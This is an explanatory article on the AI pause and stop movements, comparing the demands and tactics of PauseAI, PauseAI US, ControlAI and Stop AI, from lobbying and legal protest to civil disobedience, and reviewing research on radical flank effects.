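# Disagreements among AI pause and stop movements, and how the AI safety field has responded to them

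## What the four groups demand: a pause or a permanent ban

AI pause and stop movements are campaigns to halt the development of the most capable AI systems. They began in 2023, within months of OpenAI's release of GPT-4, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. Campaigners mainly fear that companies will build machines nobody can control, which could cause human extinction. Many also worry about lost jobs, surveillance and harm to democracy.

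Their arguments depend on a few terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people at most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people at almost everything.

The movement's founding text is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that works on the risks of powerful technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill, quotes this passage at length.

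### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and named it after the open letter. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) says the Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI is a federation of local volunteer groups that hold small, legal protests and write to politicians. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British group.

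PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is legally separate from PauseAI. It lobbies members of Congress and demonstrates in Washington, and it forbids breaking the law.

In 2023, ControlAI came out of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025, calls it the most professionalised of the activist groups. It lobbies legislators directly and holds no demonstrations. ControlAI's *About Us* describes it as a non-profit in Britain and the United States that has drafted bills for both countries. By August 2026, Leahy was its executive director, according to Democracy Now!

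Stop AI is the smallest and most radical of the four groups. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, two former PauseAI volunteers, started it in 2024 after PauseAI refused to let them organise illegal protests. The group is based in the East Bay, near San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported about 20 members at the courthouse with lead organiser Wynd Kaufmyn on the day she was due to stand trial. Stop AI removed both founders in 2025, and by April 2026 five people led it jointly.

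### What would have to be true for development to resume?

Whether a prohibition has stated conditions for ending distinguishes the demands better than the words "pause" and "ban" do. A pause and a conditional ban are the same thing, because both end when stated conditions are met. A permanent ban has no such conditions. A later parliament could still repeal it, but people who wanted to resume development would first have to win a political fight to change the law, whereas under a pause they would only have to show that they had met its conditions.

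The 2023 letter specified a minimum length for the pause, six months, and little else, so a laboratory could then have resumed work without any progress on safety. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI instead demands a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI does not expect any country to stop alone, because companies and states both gain from being ahead, so it wants a treaty. As precedents, it cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals. Its other route to a halt is the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for large training runs, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of these firms stopped, the whole industry would stop.

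PauseAI US campaigns for the same temporary halt. Local activists have pressed the treaty demand too. PauseAI DC announced a *DC March for an AI Treaty* from the Capitol to the State Department to ask for negotiations to begin, though the event page lists only seven attendees. Elmore's public language is sometimes stronger than the policy. In a 2024 documentary she holds a sign with the words "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", which, taken literally, implies a permanent ban. But a placard is weak evidence of policy, and the organisation's name and programme still point to a pause.

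ControlAI wants a long pause on building superintelligence, a narrower target than PauseAI's. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, asks governments for rules strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It then asks for international institutions to keep those rules in place while scientists learn to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

The best-known conditional ban is the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. These conditions are nearly the same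 as PauseAI's two, which are safety and some form of public consent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups issued in March 2026, repeats the condition of scientific consensus.

PauseAI does differ from the signatories in what it wants to halt. A pause on frontier AI would stop the leading companies' next training runs on the day it took effect. A prohibition on superintelligence would allow those runs as long as the resulting models fell short of superintelligence, which someone would have to predict before training began. The prohibition is therefore harder to enforce than a pause, although it is easier to sign on to because it is narrower.

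Stop AI's demands differ from those of the other groups. In a written proposal, which is undated but cites a model that OpenAI revealed in December 2024, Stop AI demands that governments permanently ban AGI, shut down everything connected with general-purpose models and destroy the existing ones. The group defines "general-purpose" as at or above the level of GPT-4. It also wants a federal agency to enforce the ban. The agency's staff must not profit from AI, must understand it at an expert level, and must believe that controlling an AGI is impossible, a requirement that would exclude anyone likely to recommend lifting the ban.

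### The argument for never building it

Stop AI's case is short enough to set out in full:

1. No experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe forever.
2. Nobody should build an AGI without proof that it will stay safe forever.
3. Therefore nobody should ever build one.

The first premise of Stop AI's argument is true if read narrowly. A system could pass any finite set of tests and still behave differently later, in a situation the testers never tried. But this premise covers only experiments, while the second requires proof of any kind. To connect the two, Stop AI would have to show that no other evidence, such as a mathematical guarantee about how a system works, could provide that proof. Bengio thinks researchers should look for designs that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". He may not find one, but Stop AI's argument as written does not rule out such a design.

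The demand for proof is the weaker premise, because no technology meets it, and applying it evenly would have forbidden most of modern engineering. Regulators approve vaccines, dams and nuclear reactors on evidence that the risk is small enough, although nobody has shown by experiment that they will stay safe forever.

Stop AI answers this in a July 2025 press release, which bases the burden of proof on the fact that extinction is irrecoverable (Stop AI, 2025). People can investigate a bridge collapse and build the next bridge better, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so the trial and error that made other technologies acceptable cannot work here. This argument justifies treating AGI differently from bridges and demanding that the risk be extremely low, but Stop AI gives no further argument for demanding that it be zero. A standard of zero would also forbid an AI that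 carried a minute risk of extinction while removing a larger one, such as that from an engineered pandemic.

Stop AI makes a simpler argument in the same press release, citing a survey of 2,778 AI researchers for a 19 per cent chance that AGI causes human extinction. Anyone who believes a figure even close to that can support stopping today without requiring proof that AGI will stay safe forever, because a risk of one in five, or even one in a hundred, would fail every safety standard now in use. Only the case for a permanent ban depends on that impossible standard of proof.

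PauseAI can leave open whether AGI can be controlled. Its pause can end if researchers learn to build AGI safely, and if control is impossible, the pause will last as long as a permanent ban would. Someone who fully accepts Stop AI's argument therefore loses nothing by asking for a pause, and someone who doubts it can ask for one too. Miller made a related complaint in a 2024 comment on the LessWrong post *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, asking the group to stop tying itself to the claim that extinction is more than 99 per cent likely, since even natural allies in PauseAI would have to disown it.

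The catch is that somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met. A company with billions at stake will say that it has, and a government in a race with a rival may agree. The record on voluntary promises gives this worry some support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their systems outran their safeguards, and accuses all three of racing ahead anyway. A permanent ban avoids this problem because it sets no condition that anyone could falsely claim to have met. Distrust of the judges is probably a better reason for permanence than the argument about experiments, but Stop AI hardly develops it.

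Another reason is the harm AI can do without causing extinction. Kaufmyn told Democracy Now!, from the San Francisco County Jail, that she had protested because AI was contributing to surveillance, taking jobs and causing suicides. Stop AI likewise wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to let the members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. A perfectly controllable AGI could still take everyone's job. For people who object to that, a pause that ended once AI was proven safe would end too soon, unless the public also had a real chance to refuse it.

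Stop AI also says that it "exercises the will of the people", citing a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. The question did not specify a duration. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, which is the conditional position.

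### Stop AI's computing limits

A ban needs a limit that inspectors can check, and campaigners usually set it in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The measure is crude, but engineers can work it out from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Stop AI proposes that governments immediately destroy any neural network trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what GPT-4 took. The limit would then drop to 10<sup>12</sup>, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing.

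The worry behind the lower limit is sound. The number is not. Take a single chip that performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, about the speed of a decent graphics card in a home computer:

- to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations it would have to run for 10<sup>12</sup> seconds, or about 32,000 years;
- to reach 10<sup>12</sup> operations it needs a tenth of a second.

That tenth of a second is enough to train only a very small neural network. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight (an adjustable number in the network) for each example the network sees. A network that reads handwritten digits, a standard student exercise, might have 100,000 weights and learn from 60,000 pictures. One pass through the pictures takes 6 × 100,000 × 60,000, or 3.6 × 10<sup>10</sup>, operations, so the 28th pass would exceed the legal limit. Stop AI wants to leave room for "domain-specific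 AI tools", meaning programs that do one job, but hardly any that use neural networks would survive at this limit. The group partly acknowledges this. It would phase out everything above the limit, and writes that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

The mistake seems to come from confusing a speed with a total. Stop AI describes its limit as similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 with 80 teraFLOPs. That figure means 80 trillion operations *per second*, whereas the limit is a total number of operations, which Watson would have reached in an eightieth of a second. Treating the limit as a speed would not help either, because slow computers can train a large model if they run long enough or if there are enough of them.

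*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, also relies on compute limits. But it would let people keep the AI applications they have now, while Stop AI would take away every leading chatbot. The treaty describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips to verify the cap, and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence.

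### How the demands have moved

Since then Stop AI has changed its wording. In July 2025 it was still demanding a permanent ban on AGI. By January 2026 its Bluesky profile called for a permanent global ban on "artificial super intelligence", and Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, gives the goal as a permanent and binding international ban. Taken literally, the new wording is a large retreat, since it would allow models at the level of GPT-4 and perhaps AGI. The actual change may be smaller, because the group has always used "AGI" loosely for anything smarter than a human, and a new profile description does not by itself mean that the group has withdrawn its earlier proposal.

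Members of the US Congress have also proposed a permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill combines both demands. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules.

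The pause in the bill is weaker than PauseAI's. It would end once the department and its rules existed, whether or not anyone had learned to make the technology safe, so a lax department could end it early. PauseAI also expects countries to stop together, while Sanders and Casar would stop American companies first and have the government seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Their approach is closer to Stop AI's plan of winning in the United States and then turning to China and Russia. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without a treaty.

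The scope of the bill's permanent ban depends on whether AI must exceed human abilities to count as superintelligence or only match them. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the bill as covering a system that *exceeds* human cognitive ability. AI that only matches people is usually called AGI, so if matching is enough, Sanders and Casar are asking for what Stop AI asked for in 2025. Both definitions also cover AI capable of overpowering humanity, and the bill bans systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Read strictly, the deception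 criterion could cover models already on sale. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

Ban RSI, a newer campaign, seeks a narrower ban. Its *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7* invites supporters to the California State Capitol in December 2026 to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Because the ban would target a process, the campaigners don't have to argue over where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. Stop AI's proposal identifies the same process as the point of no return.

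## Lobbying, legal protest, civil disobedience and public condemnation

Legislators would have to pass any of these measures, and the campaigners disagree about how to persuade them. ControlAI explains the danger to them in private, while PauseAI tries to show them that voters care. Stop AI's members block office doors and accept going to jail. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US tells people who work at AI companies that they are doing wrong.

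### Lobbying

ControlAI's staff meet with legislators, explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement about the risk. Each signature makes it less risky for the next legislator to sign, and a long list shows ministers that a bill would have support. By May 2025 the group had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers, and by that December more than 100 had backed its campaign. Transformer describes the signatures as ControlAI's most notable achievement. However, lawmakers give up little by signing, and signing does not commit them to vote for a law.

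Gabriel Alfour, who works with ControlAI, argued in February 2026 that politicians lack information rather than needing to be persuaded. He said most have never heard the case put plainly and many accept it once they have, so advocates can make progress by holding more meetings. A maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia reports something similar in a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. The teacher, a volunteer with no connections, began contacting politicians in early 2025 and found that direct personal contact worked, at a time when, by the teacher's account, people with better access were not raising AI risk at all.

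PauseAI thinks Alfour's account leaves out a step. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes imagine a ControlAI expert giving a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing. She believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a growing industry and none of her constituents has written to her about it. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, who used to work in finance, compares her to a fund manager. A manager who loses money keeps his clients if everyone else loses too, but goes broke if he loses alone. A visible movement makes acting safer for a politician because she would not be alone if she turned out to be wrong.

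One real case supports the story. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. One politician is weak evidence, and asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline.

Politicians can restrict AI without voters pushing them to. No public campaign had demanded that the US government act against Anthropic, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, recounts the episode.

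Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. But they say companies and states have far stronger reasons to press on with AI, so a treaty will need public pressure both to pass and to survive. The June order is fairly consistent with this argument. Officials issued it under powers they already had, without asking legislators to take a risk, and the models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later. A treaty would have to hold for years against companies lobbying to end it. The order shows that governments can act without pressure from voters, but it doesn't refute the claim PauseAI's case depends on, that such action won't last without that pressure.

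PauseAI's volunteers lobby too. In 2025 they and others contacted US senators about a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. PauseAI lists this among its American work, but the margin was too wide for any single group's letters to have decided the result.

### Legal protest

PauseAI explains its own place in the movement with a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American strategist of social movements. In his *Movement Action Plan* (2001), Moyer argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once, and tends to stall if one role is empty or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes apply the roles to AI like this:

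- **Citizens** understand the problem and treat worrying about it as normal. Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio belong here, along with the people who explain AI risk to the public.
- **Change agents** organise those citizens into groups that politicians can see and count. This is PauseAI's role.
- **Reformers** work inside institutions, briefing politicians and drafting laws, as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do.
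- **Rebels** force the issue onto the public agenda through opposition and defiance.

Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI's marches are meant to show politicians its unity, numbers and commitment, though they expect most readers to take the group for a rebel because it protests. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement impresses politicians by these three qualities and by its worthiness. A pile of letters, even badly written ones, displays the same three, because a legislator's office cares more about how many people wrote than about how well they argued. Defiance would undermine this display. Parts of the industry already try to portray opponents of local data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents, and ordinary people would find it harder to join a group that looked rebellious.

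PauseAI has kept to this since November 2023, when it protested outside the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In May 2024 it coordinated protests in thirteen countries. In June 2025 it gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse the company of breaking its safety commitments, and 60 policymakers signed an open letter that its British group wrote to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis.

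A protest meant to show public support can backfire if few people attend. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, and a politician could reasonably conclude from that turnout that voters don't care about AI risk. Da Rui and Fournes reply that movements grow in bursts, when a shocking event brings in masses of new people, and that only an organisation built beforehand can make use of them. That is plausible, but if so, nobody can tell from current turnout whether the strategy is working.

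Polls and local votes suggest a larger constituency. Wiblin notes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Wilkins found in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (September 2026) that neither American party was willing to use this mistrust. The November midterms then suggested that both had misjudged it. Gage reports in *The AI Factions* (2026) that 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry.

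This is awkward for PauseAI, which wants a mass constituency but avoids the one that has just shown it can win votes. It has chosen to keep its distance from general anti-AI feeling in case the public takes it for a group that simply hates technology. The poll doesn't show that half the electorate fears extinction, because the question combined AI with data centres, which people also oppose over noise, water and electricity bills. Da Rui and Fournes would say that a movement built on complaints about electricity bills will not hold out for a treaty on superintelligence. They may be right, but then PauseAI has to build most of its constituency from scratch.

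### Civil disobedience

PauseAI's ban on law-breaking led to the founding of its main rival. After Elmore turned them down, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group, which drew on people who had gathered around a "No AGI" hashtag. PauseAI US says it has not worked with the group since.

Stop AI began by blockading OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Police have arrested several members since 2024, including Reichstadter and two others at a blockade in February 2025. That September, Reichstadter was one of three people who went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. A hunger strike breaks no law, so it isn't strictly civil disobedience, but it works similarly because the protester accepts suffering to show that the danger is serious.

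The arrests gave Stop AI a chance to make its case in court. In the autumn of 2025, an employee of the San Francisco public defender's office walked on stage during an event with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him a subpoena to appear at the protesters' trial. Stop AI wanted to question the industry in public, so this was probably more useful to the group than the blockade itself.

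Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, over the February 2025 blockade. She had chained and locked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters and refused to move, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). In June 2026 the jury convicted her of four offences: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report whose title means "the first in the world". Brooke Jenkins, the District Attorney, said the jurors had rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end".

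Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail and had about a week left after credit for time served, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She went to jail on 14 August, saying she wanted to "sound the alarm". IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. One woman's week in jail made the news in Britain, Israel and Jordan, which few of PauseAI's legal marches have managed.

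Others have since used similar tactics. On 10 August 2026, a few days before Kaufmyn reported to jail, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

Stop AI's theory is that publicity from arrests and trials will draw in more people until 3.5 per cent of the population is taking part, at which point the government will have to give way. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, roughly 600,000 times the 20 or so members who came to the courthouse with Kaufmyn.

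The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that none had failed once its peak participation reached 3.5 per cent of the population. Those campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A dictator can fall within days once soldiers and officials stop obeying, but a ban on AGI needs a legislature to pass a law, an agency to enforce it for decades, and other countries to do the same. Nobody has shown that the threshold applies to that kind of goal. Reaching it may not even have caused the original campaigns to succeed, since a government facing protests by 3.5 per cent of the population has usually lost much of its support already.

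Even if the threshold did apply, it would count everyone who turned up, including people who only marched. It therefore supports holding very large protests, and the risk of jail tends to keep protests small. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause. Those who went were more likely to have organising experience and to know other people who were going, and strength of belief made less difference. If the same holds for AI, alarming strangers through the news will not bring enough people to a blockade. Stop AI would first need to build friendships and local groups, as PauseAI is doing.

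One answer to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* argues that campaigners are copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus that supports it, and that blockading an office over extinction risk makes them look like caricatures of doomsayers. The writer compares it to staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. That goes too far, because some of the most eminent scientists in the field now call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, a blockade shows passers-by only that somebody is very worried, and gives them no particular reason to believe the protesters.

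### Public condemnation

Stop AI's members condemn individuals as well as companies. In February 2025 one member climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired the trust that helps govern Anthropic. That April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who has since signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

Elmore forbids illegal protest but shares some of this anger. She wrote on X that "it's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." She also called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" when he announced that he was joining Anthropic, according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an interview with her. Carlsmith had written a long, anguished explanation, in which he said that companies like Anthropic were building something with a significant probability of destroying humanity's whole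 future. Elmore dismissed the post as "grade A cope".

She argues that this is an emergency and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, whereas an angry confrontation may be the first step towards someone changing their mind. She also says that calling people out brings in donations and volunteers. Some of her supporters go further and say that a lasting halt requires AI research to become taboo, and that someone has to start enforcing the taboo.

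Carlsmith is a strong example for Elmore because he cannot claim he didn't know the risk. Someone who helps build something he believes may kill everyone does seem to owe the rest of us an explanation. But whether he is doing wrong depends on what his presence changes. If a safety researcher at Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely, joining may be right even though the company's work is reckless. If he mainly makes the company look responsible, Elmore has a point. She assumes the answer when she calls him a "sellout", and she also accuses him of acting for money, which she cannot know.

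The objections are partly about accuracy. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, complains that Elmore likened him to a defender of slavery over a post about a conference he had attended with people from AI companies. He says the post was a joke. At least one other reader also took it as friendliness towards the companies, so the misreading may have been honest. But the tactic involves judging character from a few lines on social media, which easily goes wrong, and in this case the target was someone working on the same problem.

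Others object on strategic grounds. Elmore has written about Nuremberg-style trials for AI developers after a disaster that turns the public against them, which gives AI company staff a reason to fear her side winning. An engineer who might have resigned and testified to Congress has less reason to do so if the people he would be helping want to put him on trial. Her defenders rightly reply that trials are how a civilised society deals with people who endanger others, and that calling for one is the opposite of calling for violence, but this doesn't remove the strategic problem.

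PauseAI rejects personal attacks altogether. After the attacks on Altman's home in 2026, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* said that the organisation avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, not merely because they don't work. Later that year, PauseAI formally withdrew its endorsement of the leadership of PauseAI US. Its announcement supported pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on character as incompatible with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. It argued that a movement cannot win by vilifying people it hopes to bring into discussions, and that many in AI safety are starting to favour a pause and should find it easy to change their position. Elmore holds that her criticism of individuals speaks for PauseAI US as well as for herself, which makes it hard to support the organisation while rejecting her posts.

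PauseAI was probably right to separate, but its stated rule is too broad. Insulting someone is not violence, and character sometimes matters. If a company's leader has broken several safety promises, voters need to know whether to trust the next one, and pointing out that record is already a judgement of character. A narrower rule would serve the same purpose, under which an organisation should stick to what people verifiably did and said, and leave judgements of their character to individual members.

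Neither side has much evidence about results. Elmore says confrontation brings people in, while a newcomer to PauseAI's British group said her hostility nearly kept them from joining, because they assumed PauseAI endorsed it. As long as the two organisations share a name, most people who come across them will make the same assumption.

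## Whether radical protest helps or harms moderate campaigners

PauseAI and ControlAI cannot control what Stop AI does, but its actions may change how the public sees them. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. A group that writes letters can look reasonable compared with people who chain doors shut, but the public can also associate it with them and see it as part of a fanatical movement.

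The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984. He had tracked donations to seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). As radical black organisations grew more prominent, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP, and Haines found no sign of the white backlash that people expected. But donations might have risen anyway as civil rights came to dominate the news. Causation could also run the other way, since radicals sometimes escalate because moderates are winning.

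A group can be radical in its demands or in its tactics. Stop AI is the most radical of the four groups in both. PauseAI and PauseAI US demand nearly as much but forbid law-breaking, while ControlAI has the narrowest demand and the mildest tactics. Holly Elmore's attacks on individuals are harder to classify because they are legal but many people find them extreme.

### Evidence from other movements

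Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effects of radical demands and radical tactics separately. In one of their two experiments, 1,656 people read about a climate group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, others that its activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully. Average support for this second group was 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwing and 69 among the rest.

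The other experiment, on animal rights, had a similar result with 1,116 participants. One group's use of radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. It also cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain.

Radical demands had no such effect. Some participants read that the climate group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and others that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years. This made no significant difference to support for the moderate group. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does not make a pause look moderate, and PauseAI does not help ControlAI by demanding more. The result is evidence against some activists' hope that extreme demands will widen the range of policies people are willing to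 consider, but it isn't conclusive, because the experiments measured opinions immediately and such a change might take years.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes a contrast more likely, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. The tactics they described were also much more extreme than Stop AI's. The animal rights activists blocked office entrances, but they also poured blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and some advocated violence. Blocking doors alone might produce a smaller contrast, or none.

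Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. The pollster YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

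That rise proves little by itself, because the COP27 climate summit was in the news at the same time. The better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth. They did not tend to become keener on climate policies, which one might expect if the summit were the whole explanation. But the study had no comparison group that missed the protests, and asking about both organisations in one survey may have sharpened the contrast. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Simpson also worked on the other main finding in favour of a positive effect, so the two are not fully independent.

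The survey also showed signs of polarisation. Among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, those more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less, while among people who already identified with the charity, those more aware tended to support them more. The trend was weak, and it was not statistically significant for changes over the two weeks. A stronger trend would hurt AI campaigners, who currently have large majorities on their side, because half of those supporters might start to see AI risk as the other side's issue.

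Two of the researchers behind the positive experiments had earlier found negative effects. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion protest. Participants supported movements less when members used extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, and in five of the six experiments these tactics also lowered support for the cause. Participants judged the tactics immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less.

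Most of these findings are compatible, because the researchers measured different things. Feinberg and colleagues asked about the movement whose own members had taken the extreme action, so participants had no separate moderate group to prefer, whereas Simpson and colleagues included one. Someone can dislike the people blocking a road, think better of those who lobby politely, and keep the same view of fossil fuels. Other researchers have found roughly this pattern. In a survey experiment on mass obstruction by climate activists, Joly found that people disliked the tactics but did not support the activists' goals significantly less. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from Nylund and colleagues, who tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint turned participants against the activists,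 but there was no evidence that they harmed the wider movement or its cause.

By contrast, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no benefit for a more moderate climate group. Researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 French people one of several protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. Extreme actions reduced support for the protesting group, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme actions caused larger losses. The sample was nearly three times as large as those of Simpson and colleagues' two experiments combined, so chance is unlikely to explain the missing benefit. The difference in results may depend on details of how people learn about the two groups, or on the country.

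Radical protest can therefore help moderate campaigners, but it does so unreliably, and the effect is small where it appears. There is much stronger evidence that it makes the radical group itself less popular. Disruption can still force an issue onto the agenda even when people dislike the activists. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) credits the group with making new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue, and concludes that it did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's climate targets. The group's effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

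Nobody appears to have run a survey experiment on AI protest, so campaigners have to extrapolate from much better-known movements. After the M25 protests, 92 per cent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab suspects that figure is inflated, but even so, Stop AI is far less well known, and PauseAI has far less standing than Friends of the Earth. Voters who have heard of neither AI group cannot prefer one to the other, and Social Change Lab cautions that the benefit to moderates may be greatest in large movements, where people can more easily tell them from the radicals.

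These studies also measured the opinions of ordinary people, whereas ControlAI mainly needs to persuade legislators. A legislator who has attended one of its briefings is unlikely to confuse its staff with protesters who chain doors shut. ControlAI is therefore probably less likely to be harmed by association with radical protesters than PauseAI, which the public encounters mostly through news reports and street protests.

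### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

In November 2025, Stop AI faced a possible threat of violence from one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. The group said publicly that Kirchner had made statements renouncing nonviolence and had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds. The alleged victim feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Goldman identifies the alleged victim as Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders.

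Stop AI kept him from accessing the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. Stop AI says he accepted responsibility on the day of the assault, and that at first it did not consider him an immediate danger. On 21 November, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and no sign of him, and Stop AI alerted security staff at the major AI companies.

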